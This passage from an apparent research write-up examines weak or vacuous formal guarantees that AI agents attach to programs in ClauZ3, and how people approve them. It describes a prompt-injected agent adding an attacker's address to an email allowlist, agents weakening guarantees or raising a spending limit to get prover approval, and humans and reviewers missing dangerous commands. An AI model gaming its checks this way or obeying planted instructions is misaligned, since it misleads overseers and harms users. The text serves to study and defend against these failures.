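The solver must be allowed to invent enough calls to violate the guarantee. One call is enough to violate "emails only Bob", but "no address twice" needs two, and "at most ten emails" needs eleven. If the solver could invent only one call, the test would wrongly report the last two guarantees as empty. For a spending cap, the number depends on the precondition of `withdraw`. If `withdraw` accepted at most $100 at a time, violating `max_spend(500)` would take six withdrawals.

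### Breaking the program on purpose

`max_spend(1000000)` passes all of these tests because its assumptions are consistent, the program reaches the payment, and a withdrawal of $1,000,001 would violate the cap. One can see how little this guarantee restricts the program by planting small faults in the program and running the prover on each faulty version, called a mutant. Ball and Kupferman contrast this with the replacement test, which changes the specification to find parts of it that do not affect whether the proof succeeds, whereas changing the system reveals parts of the system that the specification does not cover.

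| Fault planted in the card-bill program | `max_spend(500)` | `max_spend(1000000)` |
|---|---|---|
| pays up to $501 | fails at b = 501 | still holds |
| pays the larger of b and 500 | fails at b = 501 | fails at b = 1,000,001 |
| makes the payment twice | fails at b = 251 | still holds |
| names "savings" instead of "card" | still holds | still holds |
| makes no payment | still holds | still holds |

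The tighter cap catches three of the five faults, and the looser one catches only one. Adding `only_account("card")` would catch the wrong-account fault. Catching the missing payment requires a minimum, such as "makes at least one withdrawal", because no upper limit can catch it.

A guarantee doesn't have to catch every mutant. "Emails only Bob" should still hold if a mutant's only fault is a typo in the greeting. Someone has to review the uncaught mutants and decide which matter.

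Each mutant also needs a new proof. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* describes such measures as very demanding for that reason, though an agent's script of twenty lines would have few mutants and short proofs. Checking what the original proof used takes less work. In the card-bill program, the proof of the cap uses the formula for the amount but not the word "card", which shows, without any mutants, that the cap does not protect against a wrong account.

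*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb, 2025) applies this idea of coverage to verifiers that check code against separate specifications. The technique detects vacuous proofs, redundant specifications, and code that no specification constrains. It can do all three because coverage and vacuity are duals, as earlier research showed.

### Comparing the guarantee with a reference

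Suppose the user, or the user's employer, has written down a reference guarantee, the least that any payment program must promise. The solver can then test entailment, meaning whether every behaviour that the agent's guarantee allows is also allowed by the reference. It looks for a behaviour that satisfies the first and violates the second. With T for the total spent:

```
does max_spend(500) entail max_spend(1000)?    T ≤ 500   and  T > 1000    unsat: yes
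does max_spend(1000) entail max_spend(500)?    T ≤ 1000  and  T > 500     sat, T = 501: no
```

Running the test in both directions shows whether two rules are equivalent. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) does this for rules in CEL, a small language for writing policies. In its example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent rewrites it to mention production only once. The agent leaves out the parentheses around the two ports, so the new rule also allows port 443 outside production, which is the counterexample.

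ClauZ3's approval policies check whether the program, rather than the agent's guarantee, entails the reference guarantee. The approval service adds the reference to the program as an extra guarantee and runs the prover again. A good program can therefore pass even if the agent's claim about it is poor. For example, if the agent states `max_spend(1000000)` for the card-bill program, the claim does not entail `max_spend(500)`, but the program does, so it passes.

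The same method works for a list of forbidden recipients. A policy can reject every program unless the prover proves that it sends no emails to ceo@example.com. This also stops programs whose recipients come from data nobody has seen yet, because the prover cannot rule out that address. If checking a rule produces an error, the service skips that rule, and a request that no rule decides goes to the user.

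A reference for spending doesn't help if the agent's program sends email. A guarantee about the wrong domain can be detected without a solver, by listing the trusted functions that the program calls and checking for any that no guarantee covers. ClauZ3 performs this check, but it also counts calls that the program can never reach, so it may warn the user unnecessarily. It checks only which guarantees the agent has stated, not how strict they are, so an `emails.only` with a thousand addresses counts the same as one with only Bob's.

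### The tightest bound that still holds

If nobody has written a reference, one can search for the smallest cap that the prover would accept for the program and compare it with the cap the agent claimed.

Suppose the agent claims `max_spend(1000000)` for the card-bill program. The search tries 500,000, which the prover accepts, then 250,000 and 125,000, and keeps halving the range that could contain the lowest cap that holds. After about 20 proof attempts, it finds that a cap of 500 holds and a cap of 499 fails, with a balance of $500 as the counterexample, so the claimed cap is 2,000 times higher than necessary.

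For an allowlist, the search removes one address at a time. If the list has a thousand addresses and the program emails only Bob and Ann, the proof still holds after the search removes the other 998.

The search can also expose contradictory assumptions. A total of non-negative payments is never below zero, so if the prover accepts `max_spend(-1)`, the assumptions contradict each other and the prover will accept any guarantee.

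The search for the tightest cap is another illustration. The closest published idea is what Fisman and colleagues call tightening, a search for a strictly stronger specification that some system could still satisfy. The search for the tightest cap instead requires the stronger specification to hold for one particular program.

A gap between the proved cap and the most a program can spend is not necessarily a fault. If a user sets a limit of $500 and the program pays a fixed fee of $12, `max_spend(500)` is the user's limit and `max_spend(12)` is what the program actually spends. A tight cap can still allow a large loss. If a program transfers $20,000 out of a savings account, its tightest cap is $20,000.

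### How Certora runs these checks

Certora makes a prover for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Its users write rules in which `require` introduces an assumption and `assert` introduces a claim. By default, as Certora's *Vacuity* warns, the prover marks a vacuous rule as verified. Users have to switch on the extra checks, which Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes:

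| Check | Question | Example that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | Can any run reach the end of the rule? | requires x > 2 and x < 1 |
| Assert tautology | Is the claim true even without the assumptions? | x < 2 or x ≥ 2 |
| Trivial invariant | Does the claim hold even in states the contract can never reach? | x · x ≥ 0 |
| Assertion structure | Would a simpler claim do? | if x < 5 then x ≥ 0, where x is never negative |
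| Redundant require | Does an assumption exclude nothing new? | requires x > 3, then x > 2 |

According to Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the prover checks for vacuity by appending `assert false` to each rule, which is the same attempt to prove "false" as in the card-bill example. The "basic" setting runs only the vacuity and trivial-invariant checks. Certora recommends starting with it because the "advanced" setting also flags rules that have nothing wrong with them.

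Real contradictions are rarely as obvious as those in the table. In one of Certora's examples, a rule deposits money, transfers it to a recipient, and asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. The rule uses the same description of the caller for both steps, including the amount of money attached to the call. `deposit` fails if that amount is zero, and `transfer` fails if it is anything else. No run completes both steps, so the prover never tests the assertion about the balance.

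Another example is the rule `something_is_always_transferred`, which performs a transfer and then asserts that the receiver's balance is at most `balance_after_transfer`. Both values come from the same moment after the transfer, so the rule compares a number with itself. The author presumably meant to use the balance from before the transfer.

The prover's own settings can cause vacuity too. Certora's *Built-in Rules* includes a rule that runs a contract's methods on arbitrary inputs and checks whether any run finishes. If a method never finishes, every rule that calls it is vacuous. Certora names loop unrolling as the most likely cause and recommends running this rule at the start of a project.

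To find gaps in coverage, the prover identifies a minimal set of lines in the contract and the rules that the proof needs. Certora's *Coverage Info* explains that contract lines outside this set may be behaviour that no rule covers, and that unused assumptions mean the rule could be stronger. Certora cautions that the vacuity check is not a good measure of coverage and refers users to mutation testing instead. Its tool Gambit generates the mutants for contracts written in Solidity, a common language for smart contracts.

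### Why no solver can detect weakness

A solver can often determine whether a guarantee is empty, because that is a question of logic, but whether the guarantee is weak depends on what the user wanted.

An allowlist of a thousand addresses is not vacuous, because an email to any other address would violate it. If the program emails all thousand, the list is also as tight as possible, since removing any address would make the guarantee false. But the guarantee and the results of every check are the same whether the email is a newsletter, which may be meant for everyone on the list, or a message about Bob's salary, which would do serious harm if sent to them all.

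Entailment cannot always show which of two guarantees is weaker either, because sometimes neither entails the other. For example, `emails.at_most(1)` allows one email to Ann, which `emails.only(["bob@example.com"])` forbids, but the second guarantee allows ten thousand emails to Bob, which the first forbids. A user worried about leaks would prefer the second, and one worried about spam might prefer the first.

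A solver can test whether a guarantee is too weak by comparing it with a reference guarantee, but only because a person has already written what they want into the reference. Measuring how often AI-written specifications are too weak also requires an outside standard.

The hardest case for these checks is an agent that an attacker has manipulated. ClauZ3's FAQ acknowledges that such an agent can propose a program with a weak but accurate guarantee. Suppose hidden instructions in an email cause the agent to send Bob's report to eve@example.net as well. The agent writes `emails.only(["bob@example.com", "eve@example.net"])`, and the program emails both addresses. The assumptions are consistent, the program reaches both calls, emailing any other address would violate the guarantee, and the guarantee would be false with a shorter list. Unless a policy already forbids Eve's address, the only safeguard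 left is a user who reads the list and questions it.

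## How often are specifications written by AI too weak?

Researchers have found that anywhere from almost none to most of the AI-written specifications they tested were too weak. They compare each specification with an outside standard, such as a list of correct and incorrect outputs or a specification that people have reviewed.

Nearly all of these measurements concern functions that compute a result, which the specification should describe. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 blog post from Proofs and Intuitions, uses the example of sorting a list. A good specification requires that the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification.

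### A second test for verified specifications

In *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026), language models read short Java methods and wrote specifications for them in the Java Modeling Language. The OpenJML verifier then tried to prove that each method satisfied its specification.

One of the methods, `changeCase`, turns lowercase letters into uppercase letters and the reverse, and leaves all other characters alone. In words, a model's specification for it was:

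```
precondition:   the input is between 'A' and 'z'
postcondition:  if the input is a lowercase letter,
                the result is an uppercase letter
```

OpenJML accepts this specification, but the postcondition also allows `changeCase('a')` to return 'Q' and places no condition on the result for 'B'. The precondition is too strict because it excludes digits, which the method handles correctly.

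Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness to find such faults. It replaces the body of the method with a known input and output, for example 'a' and 'A', and OpenJML checks whether the postcondition holds for that pair. Spec-Harness then changes the output slightly and repeats the check. Worked out by hand for `changeCase`, six such checks would give:

| Input | Output | Is the output correct? | Does the postcondition accept it? |
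|---|---|---|---|
| 'a' | 'A' | yes | yes |
| 'a' | 'B' | no | yes |
| 'a' | '@' | no | no |
| 'B' | 'b' | yes | yes |
| 'B' | 'a' | no | yes |
| 'B' | 'c' | no | yes |

The postcondition's correctness score is the share of correct outputs it accepts, here 2 out of 2. Its completeness score is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, here 1 out of 4. A postcondition of "true" scores 1 for correctness and 0 for completeness. Preconditions get two similar scores, one for admitting valid inputs and one for rejecting invalid ones.

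Misu and colleagues used 120 methods from the benchmark SpecGenBench and 662 from FormalBench. They renamed every class `Solution` and every method `solve()`, so that a name like `BinarySearch` would not reveal what the code does. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open-weight models with 11 prompts from three earlier projects, including SpecGen. For comparison, they ran Houdini and Daikon, two older tools that do not use language models.

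They call a specification "meaningfully verified" if OpenJML accepts it and its postcondition scores at least 0.5 for both correctness and completeness. The rates on SpecGenBench were:

| Source of the specifications | Verified | Meaningfully verified |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 86% | 2% |
| Daikon | 18% | 1% |
| Language models with SpecGen's prompts | 54% | 24% |

On FormalBench, Houdini fell from 54% to 0%, and every language model stayed below 11% for meaningfully verified specifications.

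Misu and colleagues define the second rate once as a share of all tasks and once as a share of the verified ones. With SpecGen's prompts, 56% of the verified specifications fail the second test if the rate is a share of all tasks, and 76% fail if it is a share of the verified ones. The threshold is also lenient, since a postcondition can accept half of the wrong outputs and still pass.

Results varied widely between models, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the six, had a meaningfully verified rate of 50% on SpecGenBench, while the open-weight models stayed below 20%. The averages therefore probably overstate the problem for current models.

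### Searching for a wrong output at random

Property-based testing can find wrong outputs that a specification accepts, without requiring a proof. It generates many random values and checks whether a stated property holds for each. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Lean specifications before a model writes the program.

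In their example, a function should return true if a list was sorted and then rotated, meaning that some items moved from one end to the other, as in [3, 1, 2]. The draft postcondition was "if the result is true, the list is sorted and rotated". The model also supplied a test case, the list [1, 2, 3] with the expected result true. (A rotation by zero places counts.) The tool runs three checks on it:

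```
Does the precondition admit [1, 2, 3]?             yes
Does the postcondition accept the result true?     yes
Does the postcondition accept any other result?    yes, false
```

The last answer shows that the postcondition has no effect when the result is false, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this.

A Boolean has only one other value to try, but the tool can't try every number or list, so it tries random values and near misses of the expected output. It includes near misses, such as a number changed by a small amount or a list with an item deleted, because the wrong outputs that a specification accepts often resemble the right one. The search assumes that each input has a single correct output, so a task such as "return any divisor of n" would cause false alarms.

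Feng and colleagues ran these checks on the reference specifications of two published benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. Random testing found 13 faulty specifications in VERINA in nine minutes, and a slower method that uses an AI prover brought the total to 16 out of 189. In CLEVER, random testing found 18 faults among 161 problems. Proofs and Intuitions summarises these results as 10% of the specifications being too weak. But in the breakdown in Feng and colleagues' paper, only 28 of the 34 faults are postconditions that are too weak, which is 8% of the 350 problems.

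People wrote these reference specifications, so the figure does not measure how often AI writes weak ones. It does show that specialists write weak ones too, and that a good AI-written specification can look wrong when compared with a flawed reference.

Feng and colleagues also had a model write specifications for 188 VERINA problems from the problems' English descriptions. They judged 183 (about 97%) correct or defensible. The other five were too strict, and none was too weak. Random testing had already caught two further errors that a language model reviewer had missed.

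### Low scores that do not indicate weakness

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report much lower scores, but for a different reason. They gave six models the 164 small programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark, each with a description and a working Python program. The models wrote specifications for Rocq, a proof assistant. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six, then tried to prove that each specification accepts the correct outputs, an average of about 756 per problem. It also tried to prove that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs, produced by deliberately broken versions of the Python program.

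The table shows how many of the 164 specifications survived each stage:

| Model | Valid Rocq | Accepts the first correct output | Accepts all correct outputs | Also passes the test of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
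| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The best final score is 46 out of 164, or 28%. But when Yang and colleagues put their own reviewed specifications through the same process, Gemini could prove that all correct outputs were accepted for only 50 of them, or 30%. A successful proof is good evidence about a specification, but a failed attempt may only mean that the prover was not strong enough, so most of the remaining 72% cannot be counted as weak on this evidence.

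The last two columns are identical because none of the 107 specifications that accepted all correct outputs was shown to accept a wrong one. Yang and colleagues suggest that simple problems leave little room for a specification to be too loose. Their test could also have missed some weak specifications. It first used Gemini to judge whether a specification would accept a wrong output, and nobody checked the answer when it was no.

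Experiments with VeriFast, a verifier for C programs that work directly with memory, support the same conclusion. Ten models wrote specifications for 303 C functions. The specifications preserved the intended behaviour in more than 91% of cases, but VeriFast verified only 31.4% of the attempts. Mistakes about how this type of verifier works accounted for 94% of the errors.

### Obvious properties and subtle ones

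The description of a small function often comes close to determining its output. A system with several interacting parts is harder to specify, because someone has to decide which properties are worth checking. Hillel Wayne, who advises clients on Alloy and TLA+, two languages for describing such systems, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) that models choose these properties badly.

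His main example is a project in which machines exchange snapshots of security data. Its AI-written Alloy specification contains a definition and two claims to check:

```
definition:  a machine can import a snapshot if its policy allows
             unsigned imports or the snapshot is signed
claim 1:     if the policy forbids unsigned imports and the snapshot
             is unsigned, the machine cannot import it
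claim 2:     if the snapshot is signed, the machine can import it
```

Both claims follow from the definition, so checking them reveals nothing about the system. The file also does not compile, so Wayne concludes that its author never ran it. The project's TLA+ specification has a similar flaw. A single step both records that the system has detected an attack and sets the decision to "block". The property to check is that a detected attack leads to the decision "block".

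Wayne calls these properties obvious. They fail only if someone forgets a condition or an update, which makes them useful as a first check. In his view, the real value of formal methods comes from subtle properties, which fail because of simultaneous events or bad behaviour spread over several steps. He reports that he and a client could not get Claude to write a good property requiring something to happen eventually, even with explicit instructions.

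Wayne also gives a counterexample. Cheng Huang, an expert in specification, used AI to specify a storage system and got a property that relates distant events, namely that no read returns an older version of a piece of data than one already committed. Wayne suggests this may have worked because the system already had a complete specification in another language, or because an expert can get more out of a model than a beginner.

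This is Wayne's expert impression from many specifications, without a count, and Wayne warned in March 2026 that it might be obsolete by June. It is compatible with Feng and colleagues' 97%, because their problems described what the function should return, so the model did not have to decide what was worth checking.

### When the verifier's approval becomes the goal

Whether the specification is written before or after the program may also explain part of the gap between the results of Feng and colleagues and those of Misu and colleagues. Feng and colleagues tested each specification before any program existed, so a difficult proof could not have led the model to weaken it. Misu and colleagues tested methods in which the program comes first and the model revises the specification when verification fails.

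*Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways to revise a specification, which are deleting the clauses the verifier rejects and having a model rewrite them. Deleting a clause can only weaken a specification, so weak specifications can arise without a language model or bad intent. Houdini, for example, works entirely by deletion. It starts with a large set of claims from templates and removes each one the verifier refutes. The remaining claims are almost always provable and almost always trivial, which is why 86% of its specifications verified but only 2% were meaningful.

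Rewriting a clause that fails verification can produce a better one, but doesn't guarantee it. The system in *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (2025) sends the prover's error messages back to the model and requests new clauses while verification fails, including when the prover runs out of time. It therefore treats a useful claim that is true but hard to prove the same way as a false one, and the model can end the loop by writing an easier claim. Chen and colleagues observed that strong models may avoid complex logical expressions to make sure the result is correct.

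Misu and colleagues also had an optimiser improve the prompts. The optimiser gave a specification full marks if it verified, 0.3 if exactly one check failed, and less for anything worse. The postcondition "true" would get full marks. The optimiser raised the verification rate of the simplest prompt from 40% to 47% on SpecGenBench, but Misu and colleagues found that many of the optimised specifications were still incorrect or incomplete.

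An agent that benefits from approval has a further reason to choose the easier claim. *Specification gaming* means meeting the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose, where "specification" covers any stated goal or score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy, 2026) tested for it in six settings, including coding, sales and an email assistant. The paper found that specification gaming becomes more common when models are trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. It did not study formal proofs, but such training could also teach a model to pursue a prover's approval.

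In most of the studies above, the program was fixed and the model wrote only the specification. An agent that uses ClauZ3 can change both. Suppose a user sets a limit of $500 and the agent writes:

```python
@clauz3.guarantee(bank.max_spend(500))
def main() -> None:
    withdraw("card", 300)
    withdraw("card", 250)
```

The prover rejects this program because it spends $550. The agent can remove a payment or raise the limit in the guarantee from $500 to $550, and the prover would accept either version. Only removing a payment respects the user's limit. If the user or a policy had fixed the guarantee in advance, as Feng and colleagues fix the specification, the agent could not raise the limit.

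Another remedy is to give the agent feedback on weakness as well as on proof. VeriAct, an agent built by Misu and colleagues, receives the Spec-Harness scores and revises its specification until they pass a threshold, for up to three rounds. With GPT-4o, its rate of meaningfully verified specifications exceeded that of the best optimised prompts by 12 percentage points on FormalBench and 5 points on SpecGenBench. In most of the useful rounds, the agent tightened a specification that had already verified but accepted too many wrong outputs. Part of the gain may come from fitting the test, because the same scores were used to guide the agent and to decide whether it had succeeded.

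*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to the specifications in a new benchmark drawn from 108 real software libraries. Each specification must agree with the original code and reject faulty versions of it. A language model then flags any that are trivial or irrelevant.

### How much applies to side-effect guarantees

None of these rates applies directly to ClauZ3, where the agent picks predicates from a fixed vocabulary and fills in their arguments. This removes some sources of error. Many of the specifications in Yang and colleagues' study failed because they were not valid Rocq, and a call such as `emails.only(["bob@example.com"])` is much harder to get wrong. The agent also cannot write its own definition and then prove a claim that follows from it, as in Wayne's Alloy example. But it can still choose a loose argument, such as a cap of a million dollars, or leave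 out a predicate the user would have wanted.

Wayne's complaint about obvious properties is also weaker here. "Emails only Bob" is an obvious property of a program that contains Bob's address, but it may be what the user wants to know. Subtle properties matter more when safety depends on several actions together, for example when every transfer needs an earlier approval.

The tests for completeness also need adapting. A complete specification of `changeCase` allows only one result for each input, whereas "emails only Bob" is meant to allow any message. If a tester changed the greeting in the email, the guarantee would still hold, but a test like Spec-Harness would count that as a failure. A fair test would change only things the user cares about, such as the recipient or the amount.

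Misu and colleagues also excluded methods that return nothing, which rules out functions like `send_email`, because the postconditions of such methods have no result to describe. Their scores do not cover frame conditions either, although *LiveFMBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written specifications, lists overlooked frame conditions among the subtle errors that can invalidate a verification. The existing measurements therefore omit much of what a side-effect guarantee is meant to cover.

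No published study appears to report how often agents propose weak guarantees of this kind. A benchmark of programs designed to violate their guarantees would not measure this, because it would test whether the prover accepts false claims, and weak guarantees are true.

One could give an agent a set of tasks with known limits, such as "pay the card bill, but no more than $500", and write a reference guarantee for each task without showing it to the agent. A solver would check whether the agent's guarantee entails the reference. Comparing the results for the agent's first proposal and the version the prover finally accepts would show how much the agent weakens its guarantee to get it proved. Some tasks could include emails with hidden instructions, to measure how often the agent puts an attacker's address on the list of allowed recipients.

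The fixed vocabulary would make this experiment take less work than the studies of general specifications. Yang and colleagues could not tell many weak specifications from ones that were merely hard to prove. With the fixed vocabulary, comparing two spending caps means comparing two numbers, and comparing two lists of allowed addresses means checking whether one contains the other.

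## How is a weak guarantee shown to the person who approves it?

A program can satisfy strong guarantees about one side effect while its author leaves out another entirely. The following program pays the card bill, then emails everyone in a database table about it:

```python
@clauz3.guarantee(bank.max_spend(500))
@clauz3.guarantee(bank.only_account("card"))
def main() -> None:
    withdraw("card", min(balance("card"), 500))
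    for user in db_query("users", where={"active": True}):
        send_email(user.email, "Card bill paid")
```

This program uses three domains, or areas of the trusted layer: the bank, the database and email. Both guarantees concern the bank, and both are as strict as the user asked for. But the user would see the same two lines for the earlier program, which paid the bill and emailed nobody.

ClauZ3 calls this silent omission. The agent could have added `emails.no_guarantees()` to state openly that it promises nothing about the emails, but no rule requires it to. The two cases look the same to a user who skims the request, because neither limits the emails.

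### Labels for missing guarantees

ClauZ3's remedy is the coverage policy, in which the author of the trusted layer lists the predicates that matter for each domain. The policy is stored with the trusted layer, so the agent cannot write its own. This one is for email:

```python
POLICY = domain_policy(
    label="email",
    when_used="send_email",
    recommended=["only", "unique_recipients"],
    required=[])
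```

A program counts as using email if its text contains a call to `send_email`, even in a branch that no run can reach.

If the agent leaves out a recommended predicate, the user sees a warning and can still approve the program. The prover adds any required predicate to a copy of the program, as if the agent had written it, and rejects the program if the proof fails. The author of the trusted layer cannot know whom a future program should email, so a required predicate may not take arguments. This rule allows `unique_recipients()` to be required but excludes `only([...])`.

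Each domain that the program uses then gets one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Covered | the agent stated every recommended and required predicate |
| Recommended gap | the agent stated something about the domain but left out a recommended predicate |
| Silent gap | the agent stated nothing about the domain |
| Required gap | the agent left out a required predicate |

Suppose the bank's policy recommends `max_spend` and `only_account`, and the database's policy recommends `only_table` and `only_where`. The program above would get these labels:

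| Domain | Guarantees stated | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Email | none | silent gap |
| Database | none | silent gap |
| Bank | `max_spend`, `only_account` | covered |

The approval page lists gaps above covered domains and makes silent and required gaps the most prominent. In the list of requests, a badge shows each program's worst status, so the user knows before opening a request that something is missing.

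Suppose the agent responds by adding both database predicates and `emails.no_guarantees()`. The database is now covered. By the definitions above, email moves from a silent gap to a recommended gap, because the agent has stated something about it. The program still emails everyone in the table, but the gap has a milder label. The predicate `emails.addresses_from(UserRow, "email")` does restrict the recipients, but it would get the same label because the policy doesn't list it.

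The trusted layer's author could make `unique_recipients` required instead. The prover would then reject the program, because two rows might contain the same address, and the user would never see the request. A program that emails Bob once would pass even if the agent never mentioned uniqueness, but its label would then be "required gap", one of the two most prominent warnings, although the prover had just proved the guarantee the agent left out. ClauZ3 lists a clearer label as possible future work.

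### Covered but weak

Coverage depends on the names of the predicates, not on what they allow. Suppose an agent lists all 3,000 addresses at a company:

```python
@clauz3.guarantee(emails.only(
    ["aaron@example.com", ..., "zoe@example.com"]))
@clauz3.guarantee(emails.unique_recipients())
```

(The dots stand for the other 2,998 addresses, which the agent would have to write out.) Both recommended names are present, so email is covered, even if the program sends Bob's salary to the whole company.

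Coverage can also underrate a strong guarantee. If a program's only call to `send_email` is in a branch that no run can reach, the agent can state `emails.none()`. This guarantee entails both recommended predicates, because a program that sends nothing cannot email a stranger or email anyone twice. But neither predicate's name appears in it, so the label is "recommended gap". To fix both errors, the prover would have to compare what the guarantees mean, which ClauZ3 also leaves to future work.

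### Approval rules that test the program

Version 0.1.4 of ClauZ3 uses entailment in its approval rules, which test the program itself instead of the agent's guarantees. According to the ClauZ3 documentation, a "policy admin", usually the user, sets these rules in advance. The approval service holds them where the agent cannot reach them.

The project's sample policy combines the approval rule for Bob and Ann (no other recipients, no address twice, at most ten emails) with a rule that rejects a program unless it provably sends nothing to the chief executive or the press office. The results can differ sharply from the coverage labels. In this comparison, the list of 3,000 addresses contains neither blocked address:

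| Program | Guarantees stated | Coverage label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| emails Bob once | `only` with 3,000 addresses, `unique_recipients` | covered | approved automatically |
| emails all 3,000 people | the same | covered | goes to the user |
| has an unreachable call to `send_email` | `none` | recommended gap | approved automatically |

The service checks every rejection rule before any approval rule, so a permitted address cannot override a blocked one. It also records which rule approved a request. The policy admin can use the command `clauz3 policy-check` to see what a policy would decide about a program without running the program.

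An approval rule still covers only the side effects its clauses mention. Suppose a program emails Bob once and also withdraws $9,000. It entails all three email clauses, so by the documented conditions the sample rule would approve it without asking anyone. The silent omission is now in the rule instead of the agent's guarantees. The policy admin can prevent this by adding `bank.max_spend(0)` and similar clauses for every other domain. Sending every program with a silent gap to the user would be simpler, but the documentation doesn't describe such a check.

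The rules also apply to each program separately. Ten programs that each send ten emails could all pass, because the service keeps no count across requests.

### The approval screen

If no rule decides a request, the user has to. ClauZ3's *User Approval Dialog Design*, a draft design note, proposes running the approval dialog outside the agent's control, because an agent that controls the output could show the user a misleading dialog. Verified facts should come before the agent's explanation, and the two should be visibly separate. If the guarantees leave a question open, the dialog should mark the answer as unknown instead of implying that nothing will happen.

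Under these rules, the screen for the bill program might look like this:

```
Proven:   withdrawals total at most 500
Proven:   every withdrawal is from "card"
Unknown:  who receives email
Unknown:  which database tables the program reads

Agent's explanation:
"I'll pay the card bill and let people know."
```

The user could then type "who will be emailed?" The approval service would answer from the proof if it could, and otherwise request a stronger guarantee from the agent.

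Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reviews the actions of a coding agent, Claude Code, and approves or blocks them. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose for a similar reason, which is that it might lead the reviewer to a bad decision. When Anthropic included that prose and the output of the agent's tools, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. People may respond differently, but a confident explanation can persuade them too.

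ClauZ3 has built only part of this screen. As of version 0.1.4, the state of each part was:

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| separate approval service with a browser page | implemented for local use; stores requests only in memory |
| guarantees and proof results, with the code folded away | implemented |
| coverage labels | implemented |
| automatic approval and rejection rules | implemented |
| button to ask the agent for a clearer guarantee | implemented |
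| plain-language summary generated from the proof | design note |
| questions answered from the proof | design note |
| "approve and remember", which would turn a decision into a rule | design note |

The ClauZ3 approval request shows the user `bank.max_spend(500)` rather than a sentence about withdrawals, and it leaves out the user's original instruction. Someone who returns after an hour has to remember whether they asked for a limit of $500 or $50.

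*Authorization you build*, a set of slides from a UT Austin course, recommends that an approval cover one exact effect, with its targets, values and timing, and never a general goal. ClauZ3 ties each approval to one exact program, but the guarantee is less specific because it describes limits on the effects. A limit is enough for the card bill, where the user doesn't mind what the balance is. For the emails, the agent could first run a program that only reads the addresses, then submit a second program with the addresses written out. The user would then see every recipient, though few people would check a list of 3,000.

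### Do people read what they approve?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

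Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful.

ClauZ3 prompts for approval once per program instead of once per command, and its approval rules can reduce the number of prompts further. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that having fewer prompts would help. But even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands, so this would not be enough if people read guarantees the way they read commands.

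Approvers may read guarantees more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and a guarantee, like a plan, describes a whole task. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% shows that they engage with plans but not that they notice dangers.

Approval prompts can also fail to show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. All the reports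 involve damage, so they can't show how often review fails. A guarantee such as `only_write_under("/repo/build/")` addresses the uninformative prompts because it describes effects instead of a command.

Even an informative guarantee may leave out something the user wants to know. According to interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also care whether an action can be undone and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The guarantee `max_spend(500)` doesn't cover either of these.

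### Do people understand formal statements?

People who read a formal statement carefully can still misjudge it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to check specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet the specification.

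On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so calling them all valid would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they did well on valid specifications but were usually wrong about those that permitted a losing plan. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. Presenting some of the specifications in English instead of symbols made no significant difference.

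Programmers show a similar bias with Python. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions and postconditions written by a language model. One function returns the items two lists share, without duplicates. A faulty postcondition for it looks plausible but fails if an item appears twice in the first list. Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

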